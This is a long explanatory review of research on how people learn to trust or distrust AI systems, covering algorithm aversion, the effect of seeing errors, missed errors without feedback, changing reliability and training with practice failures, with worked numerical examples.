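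The researchers introduced the AI in five ways. One group saw no examples of its predictions. Three others saw examples in which it was confident, unconfident, or one of each. The final group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

Learning about this limitation affected how people rated individual predictions, but not their overall trust in the AI once the researchers had allowed for differences between people. Ratings of individual predictions differed most clearly between the group that learned about the limitation and the group that saw no examples. People who saw examples without learning about the limitation generally didn't differ clearly from either group. The effect may therefore come from receiving more information overall, rather than from learning about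 the limitation in particular.

Ventura and colleagues also gave people different sets of 15 cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. Which set people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their ratings were, compared with about 3% for the introduction. The researchers conclude that hands-on experience had the most influence.

That conclusion is too strong, because they measured calibration by the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on that person's cases. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70 out of 100, whatever they see, and the AI is 65% accurate on one set of cases and 85% accurate on another. People with the first set are off by 5 points and people with the second by 15. Which set people saw explains all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody learned anything from it.

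The raw ratings better show what influenced people. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in these ratings and the introduction added about 5%, so the two had a similar influence.

People in this study also never found out which predictions were wrong. They had only the lesion, the scores, the map and a short lesson on the warning signs of skin cancer to go by, so it is not surprising that their calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases. The phishing experiments gave people feedback, and feedback was what helped them. Using an AI without finding out whether its answers were right is a much weaker form of experience.

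Participants gave ratings but never had to choose whether to follow the AI or see a doctor, so the study can't show whether knowing about the limitation would have changed what they did.

### Which descriptions change what people do?

| What people read | Effect on behavior | Effect on reported trust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a phishing detector | No clear effect | Raised it | Chen and colleagues |
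| Accuracy of a speed-dating model | Changed how often people followed the model | Changed it | Yin and colleagues |
| Confidence in a single prediction | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | Rechkemmer and Yin |
| Error rate of a diagnostic AI | Fewer people followed wrong advice, in part of the task | No clear evidence | Vicente and Matute |
| Accuracy on a particular type of case | Helped with some bird cases | No significant effect | Cabrera and colleagues |
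| A limitation of a medical AI | Not measured | Changed ratings of single predictions only | Ventura and colleagues |

Stating an AI's overall accuracy can change how often people follow it without helping them judge when to follow it. If a higher figure makes people accept more answers, they will also accept more wrong ones unless they can tell which are wrong. Descriptions of particular failures are more likely to help people tell, but the evidence comes from a few small groups and depends heavily on the task.

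The earlier checking example shows how much time such a description could save. In that example, 80% of questions are easy, with a 1% error rate, and the rest are hard, with a 21% error rate. A user who knows only the overall rate should check everything, which takes 1 minute per question. A user who knows which questions are hard can check only those. The average then falls to 0.52 minutes per question, made up of 0.2 minutes of checking and 0.32 minutes lost to unchecked errors on easy questions, at 40 minutes per error.

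In this example, the description stops saving time once the user mistakes about a third of the hard questions for easy ones. Someone who mistakes half of them loses 1.26 minutes per question and would have done better to check everything.

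## When does seeing an AI err make people rely on it too little?

The gambling experiments suggest that people who learn about an AI system by using it will give its rare errors too little weight and check it too seldom. Research on algorithm aversion seems to show the opposite, that a short run of errors can make people give up on a good system. Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm, typically after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the alternative.

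### The original experiments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five experiments. In one, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer and predicted MBA students' class percentiles from details in their applications. A statistical model also made predictions from application details. Most participants first received feedback on 15 students, seeing how their own predictions, the model's, or both compared with the true results. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's next ten predictions or their own, at $1 for each one within 5 percentiles of the true result.

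In another experiment, 1,036 people online predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and staked a single prediction. Collins, in *An example data analysis*, and a similar reanalysis, *Reproducing the original findings*, give the counts behind these percentages:

| Results people saw before choosing | Chose the model (MBA students) | Chose the model (airline passengers) |
|---|---|---|
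| None | 65% | 54% |
| Their own | 63% | 60% |
| The model's | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

The model was the better choice for every group. Its average error was about 15% smaller than people's in the MBA task and about half as large in the airline task. Yet people who had seen it perform were much less likely to choose it, while seeing their own mistakes did not make people less willing to rely on their own judgment.

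Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model come closer to the right answer on average. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment the difference could be due to chance. Pride in their own judgment can't fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when 354 people chose between the model and another participant.

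### Lower trust, but not too low

People who saw the model perform had more accurate beliefs about it. In the MBA task, the control group thought it would be within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. People who had seen only the model's results said 28%, and people who had seen both said 37%. The true figure, judging by the bonuses, was about 18%. In the airline task, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen it perform expected about 15, and it got 6.

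These people had good reason to lose confidence in the model, and they still overestimated its accuracy. They misjudged how it compared with them because they also overestimated their own accuracy, and experience did less to correct that. The MBA participants who had seen both sets of results thought 32% of their own forecasts would be within 5 percentiles of the correct answer, but the true figure was about 14%.

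On average, this group still thought the model was slightly more accurate than they were (37% against 32%), but 77% of them bet on themselves. They gave these estimates after choosing, so the estimates may not match what they believed when they chose. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who reported equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before most would choose it.

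The participants relied on the model too little, even though they trusted it more than its record justified. Both can be true because the right amount of reliance also depends on how good the alternative is.

### How later work has qualified the finding

Participants in the 2015 study had to use the algorithm for all their paid predictions or for none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, and that they then tolerate its errors better. Chatbot users can usually keep most of an answer and change the rest, so studies with an all-or-nothing choice may overstate how readily these users give up on a system.

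People don't seem to have a strong general dislike of AI either. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They conclude that the aversion depends heavily on context and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. MIT Sloan describes another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task didn't call for a personal approach. Both meta-analyses concern attitudes to AI in general, so they don't contradict a finding about people who have just watched a system fail.

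The claim that people forgive humans more readily than algorithms has mixed support. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites two later experiments in which reliance on an algorithm fell faster after bad advice than reliance on a human did. It also cites several in which people came to rely on an algorithm more after seeing it do well. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) found that people judged an algorithm's errors more harshly when they read that humans conventionally make the decision. This suggests part of the harshness comes from seeing the algorithm as a departure from normal practice.

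*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. In two of its four experiments, one with a predictive model and one with a large language model, people avoided another person after such a mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. The 2015 data give this some support. Seeing a human's errors led to a clear drop in confidence in that human only in the experiment where the human was another person rather than the participant, so people may be lenient mainly towards themselves.

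### Does the kind of mistake matter?

Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that blatant mistakes put people off more than equally wrong answers that were harder to spot. Their results come from a conference abstract without effect sizes, so we can't tell how much more. The earlier phishing experiments fit this finding, since people agreed less often with a detector that raised false alarms, which are easy to dispute, than with one that missed phishing emails.

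An error can also be surprising because the task was easy. AI systems fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at some they find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks reduce reliance more. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, which ranged from three items in a row to seven items with a fork. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

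Participants then saw a summary of the results and bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules made it best to bid what using the tool was worth to them. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, so more errors reduced use. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

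If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, each attempt would be worth 45 cents after one error, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. That value falls by 20 cents from one error to five, but bids also fell by less than this, only 6 cents. People who had seen one error bid far below 45 cents. This looks like under-reliance on a good tool, but they had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could do it well. Some may also have disliked the risk of paying for a failed attempt.

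The evidence that surprising errors matter more comes from *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025). The researchers asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT 3.5, a long-outdated model, would solve particular school math problems. The model was no more likely to solve problems that people find easy, but participants expected it to be. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

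Dreyfuss and Raux then ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They collected real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question, and paired answers that parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. In their example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

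One group of 451 current or expecting parents saw the more reasonable errors, and another group of 454 saw the less reasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger among parents who saw the less reasonable errors. At the end, participants could choose a link to the Dewey chatbot or one to parenting articles. In the first group, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% in the second. Only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second went on to use it.

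Dreyfuss and Raux point out that parents rate a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so people who rejected it because of a strange error were giving up a good source of advice. The researchers had deliberately shown them useless answers, though. The experiment is good evidence that strange errors reduce trust more than ordinary ones, but much weaker evidence of how many people would abandon Dewey if they saw its errors in normal use, among many good answers.

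Easy-task errors mattered in the math experiment but mattered little, if at all, in the diagram experiment. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of errors if it is clear. Their participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made it fairly easy to notice that the tool failed on the simple ones. The difference may also come from what was measured. Dreyfuss and Raux's math participants stated their expectations. In the diagram experiment, easy-task errors also left people with somewhat worse general expectations of AI than hard-task errors did, but did not clearly change their bids. Finally, failing to draw three items in a row may not be strange enough to alarm anyone.

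### How an unlucky start can last

A bad first impression of an AI system can outlast a good one, even if people reason equally well from both. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too. Because people repeat choices that worked and avoid those that didn't, someone who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while someone who underrates it stops choosing it and learns nothing more about it.

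Suppose 1,000 people try an AI system that is wrong 5% of the time on tasks they get wrong 10% of the time. After ten uses, each person gives up on the system if it has made at least two errors, because its record then looks worse than their own. About 86 people give up, having seen an average error rate of 21%. Because they stop using the system, they never learn that it would halve their mistakes.

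The other 914 continue. They include 599 people who have seen no errors and may think the system is nearly perfect. But if all 914 reach 100 uses and notice every error, those 599 will have seen an average of 4.5 errors each, close to the true rate of 5%. Averaged over all 1,000 people, the observed error rate was 5% after ten uses. It is now 6.3%, only because the people who happened to see more errors stopped early.

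People can come to rely on an AI system too little even if they never stop using it completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who choose an option less often when they think it is worse. A user who keeps a disappointing AI system for occasional small jobs will correct a mistaken bad impression more slowly than an enthusiastic user will correct a mistaken good one.

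Lee and Sinchaisri give an example of this in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*. They analyzed answers from people who had managed a virtual kitchen in an earlier experiment, with a tip from an algorithm. The tip was to give a slow worker two of the four cooking jobs, which seemed wrong but allowed the fastest possible time, 34 steps. One participant tried it in the first round, took 41 steps, and ignored it from then on, taking 38 steps in each remaining round. Another took 36 steps the first time, kept following the tip, and reached 34 in the next three rounds.

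Only 24% to 48% of people followed the algorithm's tip, compared with 83% to 88% for a less effective tip that earlier players had suggested. The hot stove effect explains only part of this, because many people rejected the algorithm's tip before trying it. People also needed practice to fit the tip into a plan, so a poor first result didn't show that the tip was bad. Similarly, a poor result from one badly written prompt may not show that an AI system is unreliable.

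Early experience can matter even when people lose no information by rejecting advice. Gill and colleagues had 88 people play 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents. In each round, players made a choice, saw an algorithm's advice, and could then switch. Always following the advice would have raised their chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%, but when it differed from their own choice, they rejected it about half the time.

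Players later rejected the algorithm's advice less often when it had given more winning advice in the first five rounds (a correlation of −0.29), and more often when it had given more losing advice in the first 25 (0.30). Good and bad starts had effects of similar size, and Gill and colleagues found no one-sided aversion. The correlations are modest, though, and the algorithm may have worked better against some opponents than others, which would give players good reason to judge it by its early record.

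Players could always see how they would have done with the other choice, so the hot stove effect can't explain these results. They did judge the algorithm more strictly than themselves. After following its advice, they were more likely to reject its advice in the next round if they had drawn (28%) than if they had won (21%). After overruling it, they rejected its advice again about 55% of the time, whether they had drawn or won.

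### Can both findings be right?

Looking at individuals instead of averages resolves part of the conflict. In a short run of uses, most people see fewer errors than the system's error rate implies and a minority see more, so the same system can lead many users to trust it too much and a few to stop using it. The rock-paper-scissors results are consistent with this. The diagram experiment is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the number of errors at random and people who saw more errors bid less. But bad luck can't explain the 2015 results. The MBA model missed the 5-percentile target about 12 times in 15, so nearly everyone who watched it saw it miss repeatedly.

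The model missed its target about 82% of the time, and the feedback made those errors obvious. The gambling research gives no reason to expect people to overlook errors that common. When errors were rarer, as with Vicente and Matute's diagnostic AI, students who had learned about it only from experience still followed 29% of its wrong recommendations. This comparison is suggestive, but the tasks differ in many other ways. A proper test would vary the error rate from rare to common and include people who had never seen the system perform. Anthis and colleagues varied the rate from 10% to 50%, but all their participants watched the tool, so we can't tell from the bids whether seeing one error in ten put people off or reassured them.

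The size of the description-experience gap also depends on the alternative to using the AI. The gap is large when one option is nearly safe, like checking an answer, and small when both are risky. The 2015 participants chose between the model's judgment and a person's, both of which were often wrong, so underweighting shouldn't have made them rely on the model too much. But this doesn't explain why they relied on it too little.

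One proposed explanation is that people prefer the human option because it is riskier. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti in which people accepted a greater chance of very bad forecasts in return for a greater chance of very good ones. The airline experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, since every group thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction. These experiments also don't test the broader idea that people rely on AI too little when the alternative is their own judgment and too much when the alternative is checking its answer. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same AI record, then asking some people whether to check its next answer and others whether to answer in its place.

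Surprise is the explanation with the most direct evidence. A user who sees an AI give an absurd answer may learn what kind of system it is, whereas someone who loses 20 points in a gamble with known outcomes learns only a little about how often that loss occurs. Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong, failing 1% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, or weak, failing 20% and 60%. One failure on a hard question raises the chance that the system is weak from 50% to 67%, while one failure on an easy question raises it to 95%.

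This reasoning is sound if the AI tends to err on the questions people find hard. It fails when the AI's errors follow a different pattern, as ChatGPT's did in the math experiment. People can then give a rare error far more weight than its frequency warrants, which is the reverse of underweighting. The math, parenting and blatant-mistake experiments support this account, but the diagram experiment offers little support.

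The same reasoning can also lead people to rely on an AI too much. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 117 people to assign 60 math problems, one at a time, to either humans or an AI, and told them whether each choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so it was the better choice only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds, as if doing better on the hard problems meant it must also do better on the easy ones. When the researchers presented it as a black box, only 15% did. The researchers had chosen the success rates to make this mistake likely, so these percentages do not show how common it is among ordinary users.

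## What can users learn from experience when many AI errors go unnoticed?

In the experiments where people gave up on an AI after seeing it fail, the researchers made sure people saw the failures. Users normally have to find errors themselves, and a wrong answer can sound as fluent and confident as a right one. What they learn from experience therefore depends on how many errors they notice as well as how many the AI makes.

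### Learning with feedback on every answer

People can learn quickly if they find out about every error. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched colored dots move on a screen for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and people got feedback after each of the 50 rounds.

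| The AI's confidence | People's accuracy in the first 10 rounds | People's accuracy in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to allow for an AI that was too confident or not confident enough, but the reversed signal was harder to adjust to. In that group, 44% of people were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

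Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a rule in which each answer changes a person's trust in the AI:

new trust = old trust + α × (outcome − expected accuracy)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Expected accuracy is the probability the person assigned to the AI being right. The learning rate, α, has one value for right answers and another for wrong ones. People also learn how much weight to give the AI's confidence, using a separate pair of learning rates.

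For the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rate for trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. The model measures trust in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At the start, people treated an answer given with 50% confidence as about 65% likely to be right. At these rates, one wrong answer at that confidence would lower this to about 58%, and one right answer would raise it to about 67%.

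People don't always react more strongly to errors. With the underconfident AI, the learning rate was 0.51 after a right answer and 0.14 after a wrong one. People seem to have learned most from outcomes that showed how the AI's confidence was misleading.

These were very good conditions for learning. An AI that is wrong half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 rounds, while one with a 5% error rate makes two or three. Li and Steyvers also expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all.

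Even with feedback, people often report no change in their beliefs. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, people learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in the future. In 67% of cases, the rating didn't change.

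People may still have learned something but rounded away small changes. A small change was also often the right response. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 90% of the time and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed answers. By the researchers' benchmark, one right answer should raise the belief to only 91%, while one wrong answer should lower it to 82%.

### How missed errors distort a user's record

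In Li and Steyvers' rule, an error that the user takes for a right answer raises trust instead of lowering it. If a system gets a share p of its answers wrong and the user notices a share d of those errors, then:

experienced error rate = p × d

Suppose the user in the checking example notices a quarter of the errors. The true error rate of 5% then looks like 1.25%. After 10 uses, about 88% of such users have noticed no errors, compared with 60% of users who notice every error. After 100 uses, the figures are 28% and 1%.

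More experience evens out the luck of a short run, but it doesn't correct for unnoticed errors. If the true error rate is 5%, a user who misses three errors in four will become more and more certain that it is 1.25%. That is below the 2.5% break-even point, so they will stop checking when they should be checking everything. At this true rate, long experience leads to the right decision only if the user notices at least half of the errors. The missed errors still do damage, but the user doesn't trace it to the AI.

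How many errors a user notices also depends on how often they check. Suppose that a check always finds the error, and that the user notices a quarter of the errors in unchecked answers. If the user checks a share c of the answers, chosen at random, then:

d = c + (1 − c) × 0.25

Someone who checks half of the answers notices 62.5% of the errors and experiences an error rate of 3.1%, which is above the break-even point, so they have reason to keep checking. Someone who checks a fifth of the answers notices 40% of the errors and experiences a rate of 2%, which is below that point. They have reason to check less, and will then notice even fewer errors. The tipping point is checking one answer in three. Two people who start slightly on either side of it could therefore learn from experience in the same way, but one could end up checking every answer and the other none.

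Unlike people who abandon a system after a bad start, these users keep getting answers, but they can't tell which ones are wrong. They mistakenly count every unchecked answer as correct. If they counted only answers they had picked at random to check, they would find errors in about 5% of them, no matter how many others they left unchecked.

### Why people miss errors

The assumption that users notice a quarter of errors is only an illustration, and the true share must vary greatly between tasks. The review by Blanchard and colleagues suggests why it could be low. It focuses mainly on "organization-backed AI advisors", such as a company's service chatbot, whose answers users reasonably take as coming from the organization. People usually consult these systems to get something done, and people rarely question whether a statement is true unless prompted.

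Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between trying to verify an answer and succeeding. To find an error by verifying an answer, a user has to suspect the answer, decide to check it, and check it well enough to discover the problem. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user suspects 60% of wrong answers, checks 60% of those, and finds the error in 70% of the checks. The user then finds only about 25% of the errors (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7), despite doing fairly well at every step.

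The review offers some evidence that source citations reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. In a 2025 experiment, explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

A customer who gets a clear answer has little reason to look for another, so an error can go unnoticed even when the correct information is available. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

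Missed errors may also make later ones harder to notice. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, some people diagnosed tissue samples first with an AI's help and then without it. Once the AI was gone, people who had received no warning about errors misjudged 24% of the kind of sample that it had got wrong, compared with 15% for people who had read a warning and 6% for people who had never had the AI's help. Some people seem to have learned the AI's mistake as the correct rule.

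### What happens without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people can judge an AI's reliability without feedback. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers. An AI then advised them on five of the questions, either in a conversation or with a one-line hint.

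For the first four questions, the AI supported either the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very confident in. The researchers chose at random which students learned the correct answer after each question.

| Type of advice | Feedback | Persuaded at the end if the AI had always been right | Persuaded at the end if the AI had always been wrong |
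|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to resist the AI that had misled them. Without feedback, they were about as likely to believe an AI that had been wrong all four times as one that had been right every time. The 10-point difference in favor of the wrong AI could be due to chance.

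The students without feedback could still detect some of the AI's errors. In the first four conversations, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. They rejected about half of these wrong answers, but they didn't become more wary of the AI's later answers. A user who disagrees with an AI and never finds out who was right can't be sure that the AI made a mistake. To learn from a wrong answer, users may therefore need to confirm that it was wrong as well as doubt it.

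Jones and colleagues had expected people to learn something without feedback, because people had done so in two earlier studies of advice. In one of them, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement can be a real clue to an adviser's accuracy. Suppose that the adviser is right on two-option questions with probability r and the user with probability h, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability:

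hr + (1 − h)(1 − r)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. This difference is a weak clue to an adviser's accuracy, but it becomes useful over many questions. A user who is right only half the time will agree with any adviser on half of the questions, so they can't learn how accurate an adviser is from how often they agree.

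Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing the first four questions so that each student had got two wrong and the AI disagreed on two. Their result therefore applies best to people asking about things they know little about. That covers a lot of AI use, because people often consult an AI when they don't know the answer.

Four wrong answers out of four is a much higher error rate than in the gambling research, where errors were rare. If people can't learn from errors that frequent, they seem unlikely to learn from one error in 20. But the researchers had instructed the AI to argue for the wrong answers as persuasively as it could, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

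### Does unchecked use build trust?

If users miss errors by accepting answers unchecked, their trust could grow simply because they have no evidence against the AI. They might then check even less. The arithmetic supports part of this loop, but the evidence that trust grows is mixed.

In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, 128 students received no feedback, and their reliance on the AI started high and stayed high. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded about 90% of them, whether it had previously been right every time, half the time or never. In the first conversation of a later experiment with feedback, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. That share was 90% after a perfect record, an increase that could be due to chance, and 55% after the AI had been right only half the time. People seem to start with a lot of trust and lose it when they see errors, so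 those who see no errors may keep the trust they had.

*Usable Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of an AI system for literature reviews, also suggests that some people are ready to stop checking almost immediately. After a short session, 22 of 63 people said they would accept the system's summaries and reports without further checks, though they might act differently at work.

Other evidence suggests that using AI does build trust in it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports studies in which people planned events such as a camping trip or an office recruitment event. In one study, 200 people could choose whether to see an AI's plan, from which the researchers had removed a key step. In another, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received AI advice. The advice raised people's confidence in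 both the AI and themselves.

People who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Omissions are especially hard to notice because everything on the page may be correct. Their extra confidence doesn't seem to have depended on careful checking, though it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the rest of the advice may have been useful.

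It is also unclear whether greater trust makes people check less. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that the research it discusses doesn't directly test this in everyday chatbot use, and suggests that checking may be a routine that has little to do with trust. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, but the survey can't show whether confidence caused the reduction. Nobody appears to have followed users long enough to see the whole loop.

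### When reliability changes

Users have an even harder task if the error rate changes while they are learning it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people judge whether each of 300 images contained more blue or more orange, with help from an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

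Reported trust stayed flat in both groups, but people became slightly more willing to switch to the aid's answer as the aid improved and slightly less willing as it got worse. Neither trend was clear on its own, but the difference between the two was clear. People may have used how often the aid agreed with them as a clue to its accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time agrees with a perfect aid on 70% of images, but agrees on only 50% with an aid that is right half the time.

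In a later experiment, Holland and Neyedli (2025, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*) gave 80 people feedback after every image. They expected this to make trust match the aid's reliability, but it didn't. People who started with a reliable aid reported more trust throughout, even after their aid had become much worse than the other group's.

People's accuracy rose and fell with the aid's. Holland and Neyedli see this as a sign of complacency, or checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. The pattern is weak evidence of complacency, because even people who rely on an aid sensibly will do better when the aid is more accurate.

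Feedback helped people in Li and Steyvers' experiment but had little effect on trust in Holland and Neyedli's. One likely reason is that the dot task had a fixed pattern to learn, while the aid's reliability kept changing. The measures also differed, since Li and Steyvers asked people to judge particular answers, whereas Holland and Neyedli asked for a general rating of trust.

### An AI that gets worse and then recovers

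Trust sometimes responds to a decline in an AI's accuracy. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran four experiments with 131 people, who sorted geometric shapes into two types or tried to tell real images from AI-generated ones. The accuracy of the simulated AI advice started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45%, and returned to 90%.

People's trust fell and their distrust rose, and neither returned to its earlier level after the advice improved. The paper's abstract says the opposite, but its results and discussion say that trust fell, and Peters confirms this in Paderborn University's *AI study shows*. The first drop in the quality of the advice, from 90% to 75%, had no clear effect on trust, and people reacted only after the advice had become much worse.

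Once the advice was good again, people performed about as well with it as they had at the start, although their trust did not recover. A company that surveyed its users after fixing a faulty system might therefore find low trust even though people were using the system as successfully as they had before the fault.

Peters and Scharlau also told about half of the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, but this didn't help. AI advice improved this group's ability to tell the two categories apart by 0.85 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.89 for the group given neutral instructions. The difference is very small, and one of the four experiments favored the cautious group.

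Telling people to be skeptical doesn't help them recognize which answers to doubt. Cautious participants gained less from correct advice, while any protection against wrong advice was too small to be certain. Overall, people accepted 45% of the wrong advice and 86% of the correct advice.

### Updated models and new tasks

These experiments used simple visual tasks and simulated aids, so applying their results to current AI requires some guesswork. But users of current AI do face the problem the experiments address, because a system's error rate can change when the company updates the model or when the user tries a new kind of task.

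Suppose an update doubles the error rate in the checking example from 5% to 10%, and the user still notices a quarter of the errors. The user then has a 28% chance of noticing no errors in the next 50 uses, compared with 53% if nothing had changed. Noticing no errors in 50 uses is therefore only weak evidence that the system is as good as before.

Old experience can also hide the change. Even a user who noticed every error would see an average of 6% across 200 uses at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Giving more weight to recent outcomes helps when a system changes, although it misleads people when the odds of a gamble are fixed. But people whose trust depends mainly on a system's initial reliability, like those in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, would be slow to adjust.

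An update can also change how noticeable the errors are. Suppose the true error rate falls from 5% to 4%, but the remaining errors are subtler and the user notices only 10% of them instead of 25%. The experienced error rate falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, so the system seems about three times as reliable, but the share of answers with an unnoticed error falls only from 3.75% to 3.6%.

New tasks can mislead users even more. For example, suppose an AI is wrong about law 2% of the time, and a lawyer who uses it notices 80% of those errors. The lawyer then starts asking about medicine, where the AI is wrong 6% of the time but the lawyer notices only 20% of the errors. The lawyer notices errors in 1.6% of the legal answers and 1.2% of the medical ones, so the AI seems more reliable in medicine, even though it is wrong three times as often there.

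## Can users be given useful experience of AI failures in advance?

A lawyer who starts asking an AI about medicine will miss many of its medical mistakes. A doctor could show the lawyer some of those mistakes beforehand, when nothing depends on the answers. Psychologists have tested this kind of training mostly with automated aids much simpler than current AI. The training helped, but mainly with the kind of failure that trainees had seen.

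### A warning, or a warning and two failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures in training adds anything to a warning. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and excluded one who didn't follow the procedure. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, and they also had two small side tasks to do.

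The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults themselves. On another day, they practiced with the aid. The researchers told everyone that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and missed two faults out of ten for the others. To make sure that this second group noticed the misses, the researchers had them write down every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

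The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th, gave a false diagnosis for the 14th, and handled the rest correctly.

| | Warned only | Warned and shown two misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22.2% | 18.2% |

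*Checks are for the two minutes before each of the first nine faults.*

The warning did little good by itself, since four out of five students who had only been told about failures didn't notice the first one in time. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 warned-only students and 2 of 11 in the other group, so a few warned-only students seem to be missing from the count. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percentage points.

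By the second miss, the difference had almost disappeared. The students who had only been warned had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from two practice failures. The 13th fault may also have been easier to notice than the 10th, though the students who had seen misses in practice did no better on it.

So practice may not have taught the students anything they wouldn't soon have learned on the job, but it let them encounter their first failure when missing it did no harm. That benefit is large if one unnoticed error can be disastrous, and small if errors do little harm and are easy to recognize.

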